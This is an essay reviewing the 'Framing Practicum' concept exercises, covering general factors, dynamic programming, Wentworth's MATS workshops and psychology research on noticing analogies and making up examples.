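A general factor is one thing that influences many others. tailcalled's main example is aging, which weakens muscles, dulls the senses and raises the risk of infection and cancer. Often people can't observe the factor directly and instead infer it from a set of related measurements that all correlate, a pattern known as a positive manifold. For example, people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, and psychologists infer from this a general ability they call *g*.

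tailcalled recommends thinking about how a general factor differs from the average of its effects. In symbols, each effect could be

yᵢ = aᵢf + uᵢ,

where *f* is the factor, *aᵢ* is how strongly it acts on that effect, and *uᵢ* is everything else that influences it. Averaging many effects mostly cancels out the separate *uᵢ*, so the average is a good guide to *f*. But changing one *uᵢ* moves the average slightly and does nothing to *f*. Someone who dyes their grey hair looks younger without being any younger. tailcalled puts exercise in the same group, since it mainly helps the heart, blood vessels and muscles. That probably undersells exercise, which lowers the risk of many diseases, but it is a sensible question to ask about anything that supposedly reverses aging.

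Correlations can also arise without a common cause. For example, different parts of a warm object have similar temperatures because heat spreads between them. tailcalled thinks people often overrate this kind of explanation. If the object is outdoors, the sun probably sets most of its temperature and so acts as a general factor. tailcalled accepts that the argument can fail when a few parts have very large effects or when the interactions are nonlinear.

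In the comments under the *Framing Practicum* post, Ulisse Mini suggested a stricter test, that the effects of a common cause should stop correlating once its value is known. Seeking education and getting a job may both follow from a decision to specialize, but among people who have made that decision, the two may compete because few do both at once. tailcalled agreed and warned that most areas have several broad causes, so an estimated factor is often a mixture of them.

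### Working backwards from Boston

The *Framing Practicum* illustrates dynamic programming with the problem of finding the shortest route from Miami to Boston through a series of cities labelled A to H. Working backwards from Boston is quicker than adding up the length of every route. Boston is 430 miles from G and 400 miles from H. A driver in F can go 150 miles to G, for a total of 580, or 200 miles to H, for a total of 600. The shortest distance from F is therefore 580 miles, and the driver doesn't have to compare those two roads again. Repeating this for each earlier city gives a best route from Miami of 1,080 miles, compared with 1,420 miles for the route through A, C, E and G.

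If *V*(*s*) is the shortest distance to Boston from city *s*, and *d*(*s*, *t*) is the length of the road from *s* to the next city *t*, each step uses the same rule:

V(s) = the smallest value of d(s, t) + V(t).

At Miami, the choice is between 200 + *V*(A) and 170 + *V*(B). The computation saved by working backwards grows quickly with the length of the trip. With two cities at each of twenty stages, and roads from each city to both cities in the next stage, there are more than a million routes, but working backwards takes about forty comparisons.

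To apply dynamic programming to a new problem, a person has to identify the objective, the stages, the possible states, the actions available in each state, and how each action changes the state and earns a reward. These requirements are stricter than the post's hints, which only suggest looking for multi-stage problems that break down into simpler ones. One participant suggested building a fence as an example, since it breaks down into panels, posts and a gate, and then into cuts and screws. A commenter objected that in dynamic programming the smaller problems must closely resemble the original, so that the same method solves them all. Designing a gate is not a smaller version of designing a fence in the way that finding the best route to Boston from F is a shorter version of finding it from Miami. Without the resemblance condition, almost any project with parts would count as dynamic programming,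 and recognising it would be little help in deciding what to do next.

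## The exercise in Wentworth's 2022 MATS training, and the evidence on such practice

In summer 2022, Wentworth used the MATS programme to test his best guesses about how to produce strong researchers. A framing exercise was one of more than ten workshops he describes in *MATS Models*.

Wentworth put participants into teams of three, each with a theorist, an experimentalist and a "distillitator", a blend of "distiller" and "facilitator". The theorist and the experimentalist take turns, much as the inventors of the transistor did. A strange measurement leads to a theory, a device based on the theory doesn't work as expected, and the theorist then has something new to explain. The distillitator helps the theorist put half-formed ideas into words by asking for examples and repeating the idea back, without steering, and also writes up the team's work. Wentworth divided the roles this way because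 he finds it hard to recruit people with even two of the three skills.

The framing workshop has two prompts. When the concept is stable equilibrium, for example, participants first look for three examples unlike anything they have previously thought of as a stable equilibrium. Then they ask of each one, "what does the stable equilibrium frame suggest is interesting?" They share their ideas in small groups after each round. Wentworth suggests running the same exercise with arithmetic addition, information channels, optimization, competition or agents, none of which has a post in the online sequence.

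The first prompt is almost the same as the online Challenge, but the second is looser than the online Bonus Exercise. The post on stable equilibrium lists the questions to ask, while someone in the workshop who draws "addition" has to work out what is worth asking about it. This is harder, and closer to what a researcher does with a concept that has no ready list of questions. The second prompt is also a regular part of the workshop exercise rather than a bonus.

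### Three examples of optimization

Wentworth gives two reasons for the exercise. The first, which is also the reason for the online series, is that people struggle to notice where a concept applies. The second is that looking for unfamiliar examples pushes people towards border cases, where they find out which parts of the concept are essential. *MATS Models* has no sample answers for optimization, so the three here are invented. The starting definition is that optimization means changing something so that it scores better on some measure.

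One example is the bare path that appears where people cut across the corner of a lawn. People choose the route that takes the least effort, and their feet kill the grass along it. Someone who sees this as optimization will ask what the walkers are minimizing and what they ignore, in this case the grass. A gardener who blocks the path with a short hedge should expect a new path around the end of it. Paving the route people already use would probably work better.

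A family's cake recipe can improve in a similar way. Each time, the cook changes one ingredient and keeps the change if the family likes the cake more. Suppose the family gives the cake 6 out of 10. Adding baking soda alone makes it taste soapy and lowers the score to 4, and replacing the milk with buttermilk alone lowers it to 5. With both changes, the acid in the buttermilk reacts with the soda, the cake rises properly and the score is 8. A cook who tries one change at a time will reject both and stay at 6. Someone using the frame might therefore ask how many ingredients the cook can change at once.

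The borderline case of optimization is a soap film on a bent loop of wire. The film settles into a shape with less area than any slightly different shape, so it optimizes if optimization means ending up where some quantity is lowest. But by that definition, a marble that rolls to the bottom of a bowl also optimizes, and "optimization" then adds little to "stable equilibrium".

A stricter definition might require trying alternatives and keeping the better ones. That includes the cook and excludes the film. Unfortunately, it also excludes a student who uses algebra to find the largest rectangular field that 40 metres of fence can enclose. If one side is *x*, the other is 20 − *x*, and the area is

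x(20 − x) = 100 − (x − 10)².

This is largest when *x* is 10. The student has found the answer without trying any other field, and most people would call that optimization.

Under a third definition, which handles all these cases better, a process optimizes if it could serve a different measure. The cook could aim for a cheaper cake, the student could maximize something other than area, and walkers who cared about shade would wear a different path. The soap film can only reduce its area, so it does not optimize on its own. An architect can use soap films to design a roof, but the architect chooses the wire and the goal, so the optimizer is the architect and the film together.

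This is useful for theory because a border case can refute a conjecture. Suppose a theorist proposes that anything that optimizes must contain some description of its goal. On the loosest definition, the soap film is a counterexample, so the theorist has to narrow the definition or give up the claim. A writer explaining optimization also learns that "finds the minimum" will mislead readers, and gets some fresh examples. Wentworth thinks giving a concrete example before each abstract idea is probably his most valuable writing tool.

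Wentworth's Prototypical Examples workshop trains a related skill. Participants practice finding typical examples of unfamiliar ideas, rather than the unusual examples of familiar ideas they look for in the framing workshop. He quotes the physicist Richard Feynman, who followed mathematicians' theorems by building an example in his head as they talked. If the conclusion didn't fit the example, he shouted "False!" In the workshop, participants choose a technical paper from a field they don't know and sketch a concrete example after each sentence of the abstract. A partner is supposed to complain whenever the example is too vague, but Wentworth reports that "approximately 100% of people" don't complain enough.

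Existing Evidence complements the framing workshop by adding a check it lacks. Participants take a claim and ask what they should already see in the world if it were true. For example, if people wear paths across lawns to save effort, there should be many such paths where the pavement turns a right angle and few where it already runs straight to the station. Most people can check that from memory. Participants who have already thought a lot about a claim are also challenged to find implications unlike any they have seen before.

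### What participants reported, and how many took part online

Wentworth wrote that he had "no idea" how often people should repeat the workshops, or whether the workshops teach lasting skills. He did say that people reported "pretty high value" from doing each one once. That is encouraging, but it covers all the workshops together and comes from the person who ran them. People can also enjoy a session and find its ideas interesting without noticing more a month later. His presence may also have helped. He says the workshop on designing fast experiments relied heavily on his personal feedback, which someone using only the instructions wouldn't get.

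Online participation in the *Framing Practicum* varied a lot between posts. The opening post received 22 answers, while tailcalled's post on general factors received four. tailcalled wrote one of them about six weeks after publication, because the post seemed "kind of lonely". Another arrived on the day of publication, and the other two came in the following September and November. tailcalled also considered another practicum on "mixings", in which several broad causes affect the same measurements, but the sequence has no such post.

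These counts leave out anyone who did the exercise privately, so they are better evidence about the appeal of posting answers than about the exercise. The idea kept some support on LessWrong, where one contributor listed "Various Framing Practicums" in a discussion about what else could become an exercise.

### Why people miss analogies

Psychologists have studied Wentworth's premise that noticing is the hard part, though none of the experiments described here tested the practicum. Many used the same puzzle, in which a doctor has to destroy a stomach tumour with rays, but rays strong enough to kill it will also destroy the healthy tissue they pass through. The solution is to aim several weak rays from different directions so that they meet at the tumour.

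In an experiment published in 1980, Gick and Holyoak had 27 students memorize three stories. In one, a general wants to capture a fortress but can't send his whole army down any single road, so he sends small groups down several roads at once. The students then tried the ray puzzle. Of the 12 who heard that one of the stories might help, 11 solved it. Only 3 of the other 15 did, and two of those gave incomplete answers and said they hadn't considered using the stories. The two groups had remembered the general's story about equally well, so the students without a hint had the knowledge they needed, but most didn't think to use it.

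Bauernschmidt repeated the experiment in *Analogical problem solving and prospective memory* and found that students without a hint did no better than students who hadn't read the story. Bauernschmidt compares noticing an analogy to remembering to do something at the right moment, such as posting a letter when passing a postbox. Wentworth makes a similar comparison with trigger-action patterns.

Other versions of the experiment gave less extreme results. When students had only the general's story to remember, 7 of 17 solved the puzzle without a hint. According to Pedone (2001), about 10% of people in Gick and Holyoak's 1980 and 1983 experiments solved the puzzle without a story, 30% after reading one, and roughly another 50% once they got a hint. Even on these figures, more people failed to notice the analogy than failed to apply it.

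Gick and Holyoak also asked 20 other students to work on the puzzle for ten minutes before reading the story. Two solved it in that time, and seven more did so straight after reading the story, about the same share as in the group that read it first. Having an unsolved problem in mind didn't make the analogy easier to notice. Wentworth's habit of keeping ten or twenty hard problems in mind is different because he deliberately tries each new technique on them. This gives him the hint that these students lacked, so he has less need to notice unaided when a technique applies.

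Analogies also have drawbacks. In one experiment, students who could look back at the general's story and knew it might help proposed an average of 1.17 other solutions each, compared with 2.12 for students who had no story. In another, students first made up their own plans for the general. Of the 24 who suggested sending small groups down one road in succession, 10 also suggested spreading the ray treatment over time, which would harm the healthy tissue as much as the tumour. Only 3 of the other 21 did. The students had been told to write down even ideas they would later reject, so some may have known it wouldn't work. Still, better recognition could produce more bad matches as well as good ones.

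### Comparing examples

Gick and Holyoak (1983), in *Schema induction and analogical transfer*, found that adding a clear statement of the principle to a single story did little to improve transfer, while having people compare two stories helped. The usual explanation is that comparison leaves people with a schema, a general description of what the cases share. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, people are especially likely to retain a schema if it has a label. The practicum always supplies a label, such as "stable equilibrium".

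Catrambone and Holyoak (1989), in *Overcoming Contextual Limitations on Problem-Solving Transfer*, tested how long the benefit lasts. Some of their results are below. They expected at most about 10% of students to solve the ray puzzle without any story.

| What students did with the stories | Gap before the puzzle | Number of students | Solved it without a hint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read and summarised two | None | 19 | 16% |
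| Compared two | None | 19 | 47% |
| Compared two | 30 minutes, with an unrelated task | 35 | 11% |
| Compared two | One week | 15 | 7% |
| Answered detailed questions comparing three | One week | 23 | 74% |

The fall from 47% to 11% after half an hour counts against any short exercise. Catrambone and Holyoak attribute it more to the change of context than to the passage of time, since waiting a week made little further difference. Once students had filled in a questionnaire for another experiment, they had no reason to think the stories were relevant. A researcher who meets a new problem a month after doing a framing exercise is in much the same position.

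The 74% is more encouraging. When students compared stories without guidance, they often wrote about irrelevant similarities, such as a hero saving the day. The detailed questions drew their attention to the small forces arriving together. Students who solved the third case themselves did somewhat better than those who read it with its solution (83% against 64%). The groups had only 12 and 11 students, though, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

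The experimenters had also reworded the puzzle to say that the rays must reach the tumour "all at once", which makes the general's plan easier to recall. In an earlier experiment with a similar set of questions, 53% of students solved the reworded version without a hint, compared with 18% for the original. Nobody rewords a research problem to resemble the exercises a researcher has done, so 74% is probably too high for real work.

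Like the successful condition, the practicum uses at least three cases and asks specific questions about each. It also explains the concept first, and Catrambone and Holyoak point to research in statistics and algebra where people who learned abstract rules along with examples often applied the rules without prompting. But neither the Challenge nor the Bonus Exercise asks people to compare their three examples. Sharing them in a small group at MATS may have led some people to do this anyway. On this evidence, it would be worth adding a question about what all three have in common, which would take a few minutes.

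Some cognitive scientists object that all these experiments underestimate people. The students had known the stories for only minutes, whereas an economist who has used supply and demand for years sees it in many places. If so, people might need a lot of varied practice with a concept before they can easily notice it, which would favour doing many framing exercises over one.

However, long practice doesn't always enable people to use a skill in new settings. A survey of 1,436 children working in markets in Kolkata and Delhi found that nearly all did complex sums at work, yet they couldn't solve sums of equal or lesser difficulty in the abstract form used in schools. Among 471 schoolchildren without selling experience, only 1% could solve a market problem that more than a third of the working children got right. The working children had practised a lot, but in one kind of setting, whereas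 Wentworth's novelty rule at least pushes people to practise in several.

### Making up examples or reading them

The evidence is weaker for having people make up their own examples, as Wentworth does. When Gick and Holyoak had 45 students devise plans for the general, 22 thought of sending small groups down different roads. Only 9 of those 22 (41%) then solved the ray puzzle, even though the instructions said the first problem might help. Of the students who read the same plan in a finished story, 76% solved it. The students who devised their own plans had usually proposed about three, so the useful one was easier to overlook. Some had also left out the need to attack at the same moment.

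Research on classroom learning suggests the same. According to a summary by a reading group at Oregon State University, Zamary and Rawson (2016) taught students ten concepts from a social psychology textbook. Some students read four examples of each concept, some made up four, and others did a mixture. Two years later, in *Are Provided Examples or Faded Examples More Effective for Declarative Concept Learning?*, they compared ready-made examples with "faded" ones, where students move from reading examples to completing partial ones and then making up their own. They concluded that ready-made examples were still the better choice when both learning and study time count.

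In an older experiment, *Do student-generated rational sets of examples facilitate concept acquisition?*, researchers gave some students a structured method for building their own sets of examples. They expected this group to learn best, but it scored lower than others on the final test. This is weak evidence because the experiment's main comparisons showed no significant differences.

Making up examples does help students learn a concept better than restudying the material alone. But someone new to semistable equilibrium may get started faster by reading several good examples than by inventing three. The case for inventing examples is stronger when people already know the concept and want to find its limits, as with the soap film.

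Students are also poor judges of their own examples. Psychologists have found that they often give themselves full credit for completely wrong ones, even when shown the full definition. The same thing happened online with the planets and the heavy rock, where the definition was on the same page. A partner who knows the concept well would help more than a clearer definition.

Researchers are still working out when people should make up examples. The University of Maine at Presque Isle's *Generative and retrieval tasks* describes a 2026 experiment in which 208 university students learned four psychology concepts. Some made up examples before practising recall and others did so afterwards, either straight after first studying the material or two days later. A week after the students finished, the researchers tested how much they remembered and understood. Those are sensible measures for a course,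 but a student could do well on both tests and still not think of the concept when nobody mentions it.
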